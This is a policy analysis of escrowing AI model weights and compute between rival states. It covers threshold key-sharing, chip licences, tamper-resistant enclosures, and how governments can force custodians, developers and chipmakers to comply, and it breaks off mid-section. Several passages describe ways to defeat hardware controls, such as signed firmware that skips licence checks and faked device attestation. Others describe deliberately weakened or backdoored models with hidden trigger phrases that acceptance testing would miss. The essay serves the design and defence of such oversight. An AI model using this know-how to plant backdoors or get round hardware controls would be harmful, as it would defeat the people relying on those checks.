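# How states can defeat technical escrow of AI models and compute by law or by force

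## What technical escrow promises and how a state can break it

Technical escrow keeps an AI model, or the computing power to run one, locked by cryptography and hardware until agreed conditions hold. In ordinary escrow, a neutral agent holds a buyer's money until the seller hands over the house. Both parties trust the agent, and courts can enforce the agreement. Two rival states may have no agent they both trust and no court that can compel either of them, so the proposal is to use cryptography and sealed equipment for part of the agent's job.

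The depositor puts an asset into escrow and promises its release to the beneficiary. A custodian holds the asset or part of its key. One state can fill more than one of these roles. The asset is either a model's weights or compute. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it. Compute means the specialised chips on which developers train and run models.

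Demand for such a lock would come mainly from states that depend on someone else's AI. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes how the US administration blocked allies from the most powerful American models in 2026. It lifted export controls on two of them, Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, at the end of June, but the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access. According to an article in Lawfare, the White House science office has offered partners no guarantee that their access would continue without interruption regardless of export licensing and policy discretion. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) still listed as unresolved whether Washington's new licensing framework for models rules out sharing them with foreign governments. Treaties alone would not remove the worry, since LawAI's *Treaty-Following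 AI* lists the continued enforcement of benefit-sharing promises among the hurdles for any agreement on advanced AI.

Two states might also promise each other not to use a finished model or a large cluster of chips, and each would want some assurance that the other could not switch it on. In both cases, escrow is meant to ensure that keeping the promise does not depend on one government's later goodwill. That government still has police, courts, soldiers and the right to withdraw from treaties, so the value of escrow depends on how well it withstands them.

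### Weights and compute fail differently

A model's weights are a file, and anyone who obtains a readable copy can make more. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) says openly released models resemble encryption more than centrifuges, and looks to hardware for points where outsiders can intervene and verify. Theft of a secret model would have much the same result as open release. Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and as Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Security Priorities*, the weights are the end product of that spending, so a thief skips the research entirely. The thief can also remove the model's safeguards by training it further on relatively few examples, and keep its full capabilities. Escrow therefore cannot restore control over the weights after a single leak.

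Compute is harder to lose all at once than a model, because someone has to unlock each chip and a state gains only the chips it unlocks. Aarne and Petrie (2025) write in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that an attacker would have to compromise a large number of chips to evade limits on AI development, but may need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model.

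The comparison is reversed for the beneficiary. Once it has readable weights, nobody abroad can change their mind and take them back. If it relies on chips that need fresh permission every few months, it still depends on whoever grants that permission long after the official release date.

### The parts of the lock

Encryption scrambles a file so that it is useless without the key, a long random number. *CryptoTensors* (2025), a design for an encrypted model-file format, assumes an attacker who can copy and inspect the whole file but does not have the key. It also assumes a trustworthy service for storing keys and does not address how to protect that service. This omission is reasonable for a company selling models, but protecting the key service is most of the problem in escrow between states.

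The usual way to avoid trusting one key-holder is a threshold scheme. In a k-of-n scheme, the depositor splits the key into n shares so that any k of them can rebuild it and fewer reveal nothing. For k = 2, the key can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, with each share being another point on the line. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the key, while one share alone is compatible with every possible key. For larger k, a polynomial curve of degree k − 1 replaces the line.

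Two practical gaps remain. First, ordinary encryption cannot enforce a release date by itself, so the custodians must contribute their shares on the day, or a device with a clock that everyone trusts must do it for them. Second, whichever machine combines the shares then has the whole key. Designers would want that machine to be a hardware security module, a small hardened computer that stores keys and does its cryptography internally so that the key never leaves. Some commercial modules already erase their keys when they detect an intrusion.

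A module of this kind protects a tiny key, but running a model means decrypting the weights inside a powerful processor, where protection is weaker. The current safeguard there is confidential computing, which isolates memory on otherwise conventional chips. Gekker and colleagues write that it was not built to withstand sustained attack by the most capable adversaries, and that it relies on dozens of components, any one of which can expose the weights if it fails. They want a "secure weight module" that would put an entire AI accelerator inside a tamper-resistant boundary, but as of July 2026 it was still a research proposal.

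Claims about enclosures need some care with words. O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, separate four terms that people often run together:

- Tamper-evident hardware does not stop an attack, but an inspector can quickly and cheaply see that one has happened.
- Tamper-responsive hardware (their word is "tamper-respondent") reacts to an attack it detects, for instance by deleting keys or disabling itself.
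- Tamper-resistant hardware raises the cost of an attack beyond the budget of some attackers.
- Tamper-proof hardware puts the attack out of reach of every attacker who matters.

The last definition depends on which attackers are considered. An enclosure may be tamper-proof against smugglers but only tamper-resistant against an intelligence agency with its own chip laboratory.

For compute, the main device is the operating licence, a signed, time-limited permission without which a chip stops working or runs at reduced capacity. In the design O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip contains a meter, which counts something like clock cycles, and a throttle, which cuts performance when the allowance runs out. The issuer signs each licence with a private key, and the chip checks the signature against a public key stored in memory that the owner cannot alter. Each licence also carries a rising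 serial number, so that the owner cannot reuse an old one, and a device number, so that it works on only one chip.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, note that expiry is the only reliable remote off-switch, because the chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block any "stop" signal. A chip can also require signatures from several governments instead of relying on a single issuer. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading the check across thousands of small security blocks on each chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat more than one.

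The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which Petrie and colleagues developed for the British research agency ARIA. It adds a guarantee processor and a sealed enclosure to an AI chip. The processor sits in the path of data entering and leaving the chip, and can inspect, encrypt and sign that data. The enclosure surrounds both the chip and the processor. If its sensors detect tampering, it wipes their secrets, including the private key the device uses to prove its identity, and optionally blows microscopic fuses that permanently ruin the AI chip. The guarantee processor can either report on how the owner uses the chip or enforce a set of rules. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could have the power to change those rules. To keep devices up to date, the processor could block the chip unless the owner installs a signed update at regular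 intervals, for example every three months.

Two uses of FlexHEG are relevant to escrow. A binding commitment is a rule that owners impose on their own chips for a fixed period and cannot lift early. Controlled deployment lets a model run only on approved devices, which never release the weights. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a leading state could in this way give another state "irrevocable private black box access" to a model while preventing it from copying the model or stripping its safeguards. That would make the choice between locking weights and locking compute less stark, but a breach of any enclosure the beneficiary holds could expose the weights.

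### How much of this exists

Full treaty escrow of frontier weights is a proposal, and no government appears to have announced a pilot as of early December 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that international schemes were still concepts or in early negotiation, and that the mechanisms treaties need most were also the least mature. Ansari repeats an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to reach enough of the world's chips.

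The closest published plan is probably Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, which describes a joint project led by the United States. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, but each founding member would hold part of the encrypted weights, and its leadership would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres. This is joint custody of a common asset, not a promise by one state to deliver something to another. Aarne and Petrie come nearer to such a promise when they consider chips that would block a new model's deployment until its developer had shared it with named states. They judge this rule technically difficult without a trusted third party acting "analogously to an escrow provider", and think states would more likely enforce sharing by other means.

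The components of technical escrow are more familiar than the whole system. Secure Boot, a standard feature of personal computers, checks a signature before the machine starts, and Intel On Demand already sells licences that unlock functions of a chip the customer has bought. A December 2024 report by the Center for a New American Security, CNAS (2024), adds the examples of the iPhone's block on unauthorised apps and Google's remote checks on the chips in its own data centres. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) would store weights in isolated enclaves, each inside a single building, and send large transfers out on encrypted physical media. A copy would reach a neutral custodian in roughly the same way, with a courier carrying the encrypted disk.

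Almost all the commercial products among these parts protect an owner against outsiders, but in escrow the attacker may own the building. An earlier CNAS report (January 2024) warned that commercial versions of these technologies are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that securing weights against the most capable states could take many years.

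### An example with seven shares

In a simple example, State A is home to both a leading AI developer and the company that makes the chips. A promises to release a model to State B and unlock chips installed there on the same fixed date. Encrypted copies of the weights are stored in A, B and neutral State C. The treaty splits the decryption key into seven shares.

| Party | Role | Encrypted copy of the weights | Key shares |
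|---|---|---|---|
| State A | Depositor, and custodian of part of the key | Yes | 3 |
| State B | Beneficiary, and custodian of part of the key | Yes | 2 |
| State C | Neutral custodian | Yes | 1 |
| International body | Neutral custodian | No | 1 |

The treaty must also set how many of the seven shares are needed to unlock the file. A lower number helps a party that wants to open it early and hurts one that wants it to stay locked. Keeping three copies of the file lets the arrangement survive a fire or a raid at one site. The extra copies add little risk of a leak as long as the key is safe, because an encrypted copy cannot be read without it.

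### Forced opening and blocking

Forced opening means unlocking the asset before the agreed conditions are met or in violation of them. In the example, B is the party more likely to try this. It has the encrypted weights on its own soil, two shares of the key and a hall full of throttled chips, and it may want the model a year early or fear that A will never deliver. A has no such reason to attack the lock on the weights, because its developer still has the original. But if the escrow exists to keep something unused, A could force open its own deposit, for example to use idle chips in a crisis.

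Blocking means preventing a release that the agreement requires, and the suspect here is A. Aarne and Petrie explain why a leading state's interests may change after it signs. AI systems can speed up the development of better AI systems, so a lead may grow with time, and most ways of guaranteeing a balance of power require the leader to give up or share a very significant advantage. They expect leading states to prefer a narrower promise not to threaten anyone's security, and lagging states to press for a share early, while they still have the military and economic power to bargain. If the release is due some years after A signs, A may by then need B's cooperation less than it did when it made the agreement.

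A temporary block can also be enough, because frontier models age quickly. A release that arrives eighteen months late may give B something it could by then have built or bought elsewhere.

Early seizure by the beneficiary (B) and blocked release by the depositor (A) call for different defences, and these can conflict. Sealed modules that erase their keys at the first sign of intrusion protect well against early seizure, but they also give a depositor who wants no release at all a way to destroy the key. Blocking release also takes much less skill. B would have to defeat cryptography or open a hardened enclosure, while A might need only to withhold its key shares and refuse to sign licences. Most of the technical work on locks concerns attackers who want to get in, so an escrow could be very well engineered and still fail its beneficiary.

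### Covert and overt violation

A state can violate the agreement covertly, by hiding the breach, or overtly, accepting that others will know. The distinction comes from the January 2024 CNAS report, which sorts the settings for chip security into minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. O'Gara and colleagues describe attackers in a covertly adversarial setting as willing to spend substantial resources but wanting to avoid being caught, while those in an openly adversarial setting will spend very significant resources and do not care whether they are discovered.

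Detection is the main safeguard against a covert violator. If B wants to keep its reputation and its place in the treaty, then before the next inspection it must get into an enclosure, take what it needs and leave the seals and sensors as they were. A lock that only records the intrusion may be enough to deter B. Ansari argues on similar grounds that governance hardware should be tamper-evident, on the model of international nuclear inspections, rather than absolutely tamper-proof. Blocking can also be covert. A can report a corrupted share, a delayed export permit or a fault in the licensing server, and B may be unable to show that any of it was deliberate.

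An overt violator accepts that others will see the broken seal. B can post guards, send the inspectors home and destroy fifty devices while learning how to open one. Only the physical strength of the enclosure and the response of other states then stand in its way. Petrie and colleagues gave FlexHEG the option to enforce rules as well as report breaches partly because of this case. They cite powerful states that can resist punishment as a case where ordinary deterrence fails.

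Ansari's standard is easier to accept for compute than for weights. A useful cluster requires many tampered chips and takes some time to build, so a prompt alarm gives other states a chance to respond while the violator's gains are still small. With weights, the alarm may sound only after B has taken the model. Other states can then punish B, but they cannot make it give up every copy.

Neither kind of violator has to start with the hardware, because each share is held by a person or institution under some government's jurisdiction. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), on identity records for AI agents in China, compares threshold custody with state custody and finds that the key-holders would still in practice be state appointees, so their independence is "institutional, not mathematical". In the example, A's government can obtain three of the seven shares by giving orders to the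 holders in its own country.

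## Compelling the people and institutions that hold the keys

A government that wants an escrowed key can fine, jail or threaten the custodians instead of attacking the cryptography. The threshold determines how many of them it has to compel. Raising the threshold protects against early opening, but it also helps a government that wants to block a release.

### How one threshold sets both limits

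In a 2-of-3 scheme of the kind that the cryptographer Adi Shamir devised in 1979, any two of three custodians can reconstruct a key. Suppose the depositor wants to protect the key 5. It picks a random slope, say 3, and gives the custodians the heights of the line 5 + 3x at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Two custodians who compare 8 and 11 can see that the line rises by 3 at each step, so its height at x = 0 must be 5, which is the key.

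So that a custodian who has only the 8 learns nothing about the key, the scheme wraps its arithmetic at a prime number, as a clock wraps at twelve. If the numbers wrap at 17, every key from 0 to 16 has exactly one slope that produces a first share of 8. For example, a key of 0 fits a slope of 8, and a key of 10 fits a slope of 15, because 10 + 15 is 25, which wraps to 8. Real schemes work the same way with far larger primes.

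Suppose the key is split into n shares and any k of them can rebuild it. A state that controls k shares can open the file. A state can block a release by controlling enough shares to leave the other custodians with fewer than k, which takes at least n − k + 1. The two thresholds always add up to n + 1, so for a fixed n, each share that designers add to the opening threshold lowers the blocking threshold by one.

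In the seven-share example, State A has three shares, State B has two, and neutral State C and the international body have one each.

| Scheme | Shares needed to open | Shares needed to block | State A alone (3 shares) | State B alone (2 shares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-7 | 3 | 5 | Can open | Can do neither |
| 4-of-7 | 4 | 4 | Can do neither | Can do neither |
| 5-of-7 | 5 | 3 | Can block | Can do neither |
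| 6-of-7 | 6 | 2 | Can block | Can block |

Under 4-of-7, A holds three shares and needs one more either to release the model or to block its release. B, C and the international body can release the model over A's refusal only if all three take part, so A can stop them by getting any one of them to refuse. The 5-of-7 scheme is worse for B, although it looks safer, because A can block the release with its own three shares, without compelling anyone abroad.

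Adding shares helps, but slowly, because the scheme needs two more shares for each additional share a state can reach. To prevent a state that can reach r shares from either opening or blocking, r must be smaller than both k and n − k + 1, which is possible only if n is at least 2r + 1. If A still holds three shares and the designers want the scheme to survive its capture of one more custodian, they need nine shares and a threshold of five.

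It may be simpler to give A fewer shares in the first place. When the purpose is to deliver a model to B, A has little use for its shares except to block delivery, because A's developer keeps the original weights. A would probably still insist on some shares, to prevent B and the neutral custodians from together opening the file early.

### Whose orders reach a share

The table counts shares by the party that formally holds them, and a treaty probably would too. But a government may also be able to reach a custodian that holds another party's share. Suppose C entrusts its share to a bank in its capital. If the bank belongs to a company in A, then A can pressure the parent company. The officer who guards the share may be a citizen of A or have family there, and the bank may keep its backups with a cloud supplier from A. Any of these connections could give A its fourth share.

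B may have a different way to compel the same bank, perhaps because the bank does most of its business there. A realistic count would list every government that could obtain each share, and the totals could then add up to more than seven.

Forcing the file open and blocking its release require different legal tools. To open the file, A needs a copy of C's share, which it can seek through an order to disclose data. C can keep the original without noticing anything, so the copying may never come to light. To block the release, A has to stop C from contributing its share on the day, which takes a prohibition such as an injunction or a sanctions listing. Everyone will then see that a share is missing.

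### What governments have compelled

In 2013 the FBI was investigating one customer of Lavabit, a small encrypted email service in Texas. A federal court ordered the owner, Ladar Levison, to hand over the private keys that protected the traffic of all his customers. Levison first supplied them as a printout in tiny type, and the judge fined him $5,000 a day until he produced a usable copy. He then closed the service.

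A custodian with a share on a disk would be in much the same position. Shutting down in protest, as Levison did, would also backfire in an escrow. A custodian that erases its share as it closes leaves the honest custodians with one fewer share, which helps a state that wants to block them.

Apple held out for longer in 2016, when a federal magistrate ordered it to write software that would help the FBI guess the passcode of an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. Apple contested the order, and the government dropped the case after getting into the phone another way. No higher court decided whether the government could make a company build a tool to defeat its own security. That question matters even more for AI developers and chipmakers.

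The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires communications and cloud companies under US jurisdiction to comply with lawful demands for data in their possession, custody or control, wherever the data is stored. A US order can therefore compel a US company to hand over a share stored on its server in Geneva. But the Act creates no duty to decrypt, so if a custodian encrypts its share before uploading it and keeps the key to itself, the company has nothing useful to disclose.

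Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges both organisations and individual citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to protect any secrets they learn of it. Lawyers disagree about how far this duty extends in practice, especially abroad. Even so, treaty partners would hesitate to rely on a custodian who might have to dispute the extent of that duty with the Chinese government.

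Britain's dispute with Apple comes closest to the escrow problem, because Apple had designed a service so that it could not comply. Its Advanced Data Protection feature creates the encryption keys for iCloud data on customers' devices, and Apple never holds them. In January 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, served Apple with a technical capability notice. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* traces the power to issue such notices to section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. A notice can require a company to develop or maintain the ability to comply with lawful requests, according to CADE's *Apple challenges UK order on access to encrypted iCloud data*. It does not authorise access to any particular account.

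Computer Weekly reported on a court document, drawn up on "assumed facts", in which the notice applied worldwide and covered all the data that Apple's customers store on iCloud. Apple is an American company, but the Home Office could reach it because it does business in Britain.

Apple responded in February 2025 by withdrawing Advanced Data Protection from the British market. It said it had never built a back door or master key and never would. Senior American politicians objected to the notice, and the Home Office later issued another that covered only British citizens' data, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*. Apple went back to court over the narrower notice, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears such cases, has not yet decided whether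 the notice is lawful. The hearing is due in the first half of 2027, according to Martin (2026) in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*.

The notice could not make Apple produce keys it did not have, but it led Apple to end the arrangement that denied it those keys, at least for British customers. A custodian that truthfully says it cannot comply today may still be ordered to become able to comply by next year. The narrowing of the notice is only partly reassuring. If American pressure did bring it about, it protected people outside Britain but did not help British users.

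### Secret orders

Companies that receive a British notice are forbidden to reveal it, even to a legislature such as the US Congress, according to the *explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* (2025) from FIPR, a British think tank on information policy. The public learned about the Apple notice from the Washington Post, and the government then refused for almost two years to confirm that the notice existed. Martin writes that the tribunal rejected that position in November 2026, finding that adversaries would learn nothing from confirmation that they could not already find elsewhere.

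In an escrow, a secret order would leave the other parties believing that A had three shares when it had copied a fourth, so they would see no reason to protest or to change the key. Even C's government might not know, if the order went to the parent company or cloud supplier of C's custodian. Apple's case came out through the press, and Apple could hardly have withdrawn a consumer service without anyone noticing, but a custodian with one share in a safe has no customers to notice a change.

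Some technology companies have regularly published a statement that they have received no secret order, with the understanding that they will stop publishing it if they receive one. A custodian could do the same. But a government that can forbid disclosure may treat stopping the statement as a disclosure, in which case the custodian would risk prosecution by stopping.

It would be safer to assume, when choosing the number of shares, that some have already been compromised. If A formally holds three and may have secretly obtained two more, the 2r + 1 rule requires at least eleven shares. Finding eleven custodians who are independent of A, of B and of each other would be difficult, since only a few countries have large cloud companies and most international organisations answer to the same governments.

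### The internet's root key

A multinational scheme has held the root key of DNSSEC since 2010. DNSSEC uses digital signatures to let computers check whether the answer to a domain-name query is genuine, and its chain of signatures starts from this single key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates domain names, contracts with Public Technical Identifiers, a non-profit affiliate it controls, to keep and use the key.

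Volunteers from the internet's technical community serve as key-holders. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 in active roles: seven "cryptographic officers" for each of the two secure facilities, and seven people who hold shares of the key that protects the backups. It gives the United States as the country of only three.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of a facility's seven officers to be present to activate the module that signs with the root key, so it would take five absentees to block a signing. Rebuilding the key that protects the backups takes five of the seven recovery shares, so three missing shares would block it. The lower threshold suits signing, which is routine and has to happen on time, while the higher one suits emergency recovery, where secrecy matters more. By nationality, the United States has one officer at one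 facility, none at the other, and two recovery shares, which is too few to activate the module, rebuild the backup key, or block either procedure.

But both facilities are in the United States, one in Virginia and the other in California, and the policy requires each to store everything needed to activate its modules. The officers hold metal keys to safe-deposit boxes inside the building, while ICANN's staff do the signing. The smartcards all have the same PIN, which anyone can read in the published policy. If the officers cannot attend and a signature is about to expire, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows the operator to drill the boxes open while filming the event.

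The three-officer rule therefore constrains only an operator that intends to follow it. On paper, an American agency that took over one of the buildings would find the modules and the cards there and would not need any foreign officer's help. The recovery shares are better protected because their holders keep them, so drilling open the boxes in Virginia would not produce them. But the operator needs those shares only when its working equipment has failed, so international custody is mathematically necessary only for the backup, and the live key stays in one country.

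*Signing the root in public* (2025), a key-holder's article on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, raises the opposite danger, that government action could keep foreign representatives out and prevent them from doing their job. It suggests another site near ICANN's offices in Geneva or Singapore. Hawker (2025) made a similar appeal in *DNSSEC Root Key Signing Key (KSK) for the Domain Name System*, a post to a network operators' mailing list. Neither reports a case of American interference.

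Moving is difficult because ICANN's *IANA Naming Function Contract* (2016) requires the operator to do the work in the United States, from at least two sites there. Hawker wrote in 2025 that this clause still ruled out a foreign site. ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2025) records that a team reviewing the contract treated comments about the security modules as out of scope and passed them on to others. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) shows that the August 2026 signing ceremony was again in California.

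The root key also has a remedy that escrow lacks. If the operator loses the key or cannot reach its equipment, it can generate a new one and publish it. ICANN also replaces the key when there is no emergency, and switched to a new one on 11 October 2026, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry JPRS. An escrow key unlocks one particular encrypted file, so if too many shares disappear, someone with a readable copy of the weights has to encrypt them again under a new key. In the example, that is A's developer, whose government may be the one blocking the release.

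### Custodians who cannot comply alone

Splitting the key limits what any one custodian can give away. However severe the penalty, C's custodian can hand over only its own share, because it cannot calculate the others. But after the British notice to Apple, a designer should expect a government to order changes to the arrangement itself.

The machine that combines the shares is the likely target. If it is in C, the government there could order its operator to record the key as the custodians rebuild it. With threshold decryption, the key is never rebuilt, because each custodian applies its own share separately and passes on a partial result. But the decrypted data still appears on the machine that combines the partial results, so the custodians need to agree on where that machine is located and who can give orders to its staff.

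None of this does much against blocking, because a custodian can always comply with an order to do nothing.

### Renewing the shares

Custodians can also renew their shares at intervals without changing the key. In the small example, they add a random line through zero, say 6x, to the line 5 + 3x. The new line, 5 + 9x, still starts at 5, but with numbers that wrap at 17 the three shares are now 14, 6 and 15. A thief who took the 8 last year and takes the 6 this year will calculate the wrong key, 10. In a real scheme each custodian supplies part of the randomness, so nobody has to trust a single dealer.

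If custodians erase their old shares at each renewal, a thief must collect k shares between one renewal and the next. This protects well against a slow series of burglaries or bribes, but poorly against a government with a standing order, which can collect the new share after every renewal. Under a secrecy order, the captured custodian would take part in each renewal as if nothing had happened.

Inspections can also fail to detect copying. IANA's policy requires a yearly inventory in which each recovery shareholder proves they have their share. This would reveal that a share had been lost, but not that it had been copied.

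Renewal is more useful once the other custodians know that a government controls one custodian, because they can then issue new shares and leave that one out. But they need k of the current shares to do this, so a state that already has enough shares to block the release can also block the renewal.

### Immunity and data embassies

Another approach is to keep a share where the host country's police and courts have no authority over it. In 2017 Estonia signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep Estonian government data and information systems in a data centre there, often called a data embassy. As Laura Kask explains in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, Estonia did not want to be the first to test in court whether the Vienna Convention, the main treaty on diplomatic relations, covered such a site. Monaco followed with its own site in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to luxembourg.public.lu's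 *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

The agreement's full text accompanies the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* No 7185 (2017), the bill put before Luxembourg's parliament. The agreement exempts the premises and the data from search, requisition and seizure, and gives Estonia's equipment immunity from every form of legal process. No Luxembourg official, whether from the police, the army or the courts, may enter without Estonia's approval, which the agreement presumes in a fire or another dangerous emergency. Luxembourg must protect the site as well as it protects its own sites. Either country can end the agreement with 24 months' notice, and afterwards Luxembourg may hand the data only to a representative of Estonia.

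On similar terms, an ordinary search warrant in C could not reach a share held there. If a minister in C asked the police to fetch it, the police would have legal grounds to refuse. The two-year notice period would also leave ample time to issue new shares and move them elsewhere.

This kind of immunity restrains the host state but not the owner of the data. Estonia has full control of its data in Luxembourg, as it intended. If A put its three shares in a data embassy in C, A would still control them. The agreement also gives no immunity to individuals, as the Luxembourg government's commentary on the bill makes clear. A technician who knows how to reach the share has only the ordinary protection of the law, and a third country can still pressure that technician's family or employer.

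An international organisation is a better holder for a neutral share, because no single member state should be able to give it orders. Several already had data centres in Luxembourg before Estonia opened its data embassy there. Agreements with host countries commonly protect an organisation's premises and archives, and its officials in their official work. But those officials still have houses and relatives in their home countries, and the organisation depends on its members for money. If A pays a large part of the budget, it may be able to delay a release without giving anyone an order.

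Immunity offers a legal claim but little physical protection against a host country that is willing to break the agreement. C's police could declare an emergency, enter the room and copy the share in an afternoon. Under the Luxembourg agreement, disputes that the two countries cannot settle by negotiation go to a three-member arbitral tribunal, and the first appointments alone can take two months.

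## Compelling AI developers and chipmakers

The companies that build an escrowed system can often unlock it or shut it down with the same tools they use to maintain it. A government that can give those companies orders may not need any extra key shares, and it never has to open a sealed enclosure. In the running example, State A can give orders to both the model's developer and the chipmaker, because both operate there.

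### What the makers control

Every AI chip runs firmware, the low-level software that controls, among other things, whether the chip requires an operating licence. When the chip starts, it checks the firmware's signature much as it checks a licence. The chipmaker holds the signing key, so if it signs firmware that skips the licence check, the chip will run it. The enclosure's sensors will not react, because nobody has touched the enclosure.

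In nearly all designs the chipmaker vouches for genuine devices, and in the simplest ones it also issues the licences. Each chip receives its own private key at the factory, and the maker signs a certificate that the key belongs to a real device. Before sending anything secret to a remote machine, a custodian sends it a random number. The machine signs the number together with a fingerprint of its software, and the custodian checks the signature against the certificate.

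Remote attestation proves only that the chipmaker certified a device's key. If a government made the chipmaker certify a key stored on an ordinary computer, custodians who followed every step correctly could send the model to an unprotected machine. The chipmaker can also revoke a genuine device's certificate, and the custodians would then have to treat the device as a fake.

The developer has the most power when it supplies the file for escrow, because once the file is encrypted, nobody can see what it contains without opening the escrow.

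### Orders to withhold, hand over or alter

A government can order a maker to withhold something, to hand something over, or to alter the product.

| Order | To the developer | To the chipmaker |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | Keep back the model or the software that runs it | Stop signing licences and updates |
| Hand over | Surrender the weights | Surrender the private signing key |
| Alter | Deposit a false or weakened model | Sign firmware that breaks the agreed rules |

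Withholding requires the least work from a company, because its engineers don't have to build anything. On the release date, State A's chipmaker would not sign licences for the chips in State B. Even if B, neutral State C and the international body pooled their four shares and rebuilt the key on time, B would be able to read the model but its chips would still be throttled.

If the escrow is meant to deliver the weights to B, A gains little by ordering the developer to hand them over, since the developer's copy is already on A's territory. The chipmaker's signing key is more useful. An agency with the key could sign firmware and licences without the company's engineers, and perhaps without its managers learning what the agency had signed. If the agreement were meant to keep a cluster in A idle, A could use the key to switch the chips back on.

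Altering the product is much harder, because skilled staff have to make something new that will pass inspection. A might want firmware that slows the chips in B while reporting that they run normally. B could refuse to install it. But Petrie and colleagues' guarantee processor can block a chip whose owner does not install a signed update every few months, so B would have to install an update it distrusts or lose the use of its chips.

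### A false or weakened deposit

A's government could also tell the developer to deposit something other than the promised model. Random data would be the crudest substitute, though it would look like any encrypted file. An older model of the same size would be harder to expose. The real model might be the hardest to expose if the developer first trained it to fail at tasks A cares about, such as chip design. Without earlier checks, B would discover the fraud only after the release, perhaps years later.

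A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, solves part of the problem. Changing even one number in the file changes the hash, so if the developer publishes the hash on the day of the deposit, B can later confirm that it received the same file. But the hash does not prove that the file was the promised model.

B has to test the model before anyone seals it. Inspectors from B and C could load the weights onto an isolated machine and test the model with prompts for several weeks. The same machine would then calculate the hash and encrypt the file, so that the developer could not show the inspectors one model and deposit another. If the model is already on sale, the inspectors can give the commercial version the same prompts and compare the answers. For an unreleased model, they would have to rely on the developer's test results and on copies saved at successive stages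 of training.

Testing is more likely to expose a defect that appears often. If the model fails on a fraction p of questions, N independent questions will expose the defect at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is one in a thousand, 3,000 questions give about a 95% chance. The inspectors must still recognise the failure as sabotage and not an ordinary mistake. They would be very unlikely to find a defect that appears only after a long secret phrase, because no feasible number of questions is likely to include that phrase.

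The US military already carries out acceptance tests on Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that cloud providers and the Defense Department evaluate each new model, without Anthropic's supervision, before anyone uses it in operations. In March 2026, a senior defence official warned that Claude could still contain hidden biases or backdoors. Judge Rita Lin observed that the government's record did not explain why its own testing would miss them. B would have more reason to worry, because the developer would answer to a government that might want the deposit to fail.

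### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

The official's warning came out of a contract dispute that began in autumn 2025. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Both were purely contractual, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the military used the model.

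On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Hegseth said that if it did not, the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners and from other agencies, or it might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

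The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that Congress had most recently extended through September 2026, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, argues that the Act's reach depends on what the government demands. The government has a well-established power to demand priority access to a product the company already sells, and regularly uses it in defence procurement. The Act also gives it broader powers to make companies accept contracts and to allocate goods and services, but the government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, and courts have hardly tested it.

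A demand for Claude without the contractual restrictions would fall into this less certain area. The government could argue that it wanted the same model on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of its service, and that an unrestricted Claude is a product it doesn't offer to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

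Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove its built-in safeguards would be harder to justify, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. A federal regulation lets companies reject orders for items they do not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The government could reply that the Act's definition of services includes developing a critical technology. It would also have a stronger legal basis than the FBI had against Apple in 2016, because the FBI relied on a statute that only fills procedural gaps. But Rozenshtein expects that courts might still be unwilling to make a company build something that conflicts with its own product, and retraining would raise unsettled free speech questions.

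If the Act covered an escrow dispute at all, an order to hand over existing weights would probably be as contestable as the demand for unrestricted Claude, because a developer that sells only access to its model could argue that it does not supply weights as a product. An order to train and deposit a weakened model would resemble forced retraining. The threat of either order could still pressure a company to comply. The Act carries criminal penalties, so Rozenshtein expects a company to comply under protest while it asks a court for relief. Hegseth needed only to make the threat credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour.

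### The designation and the lawsuits

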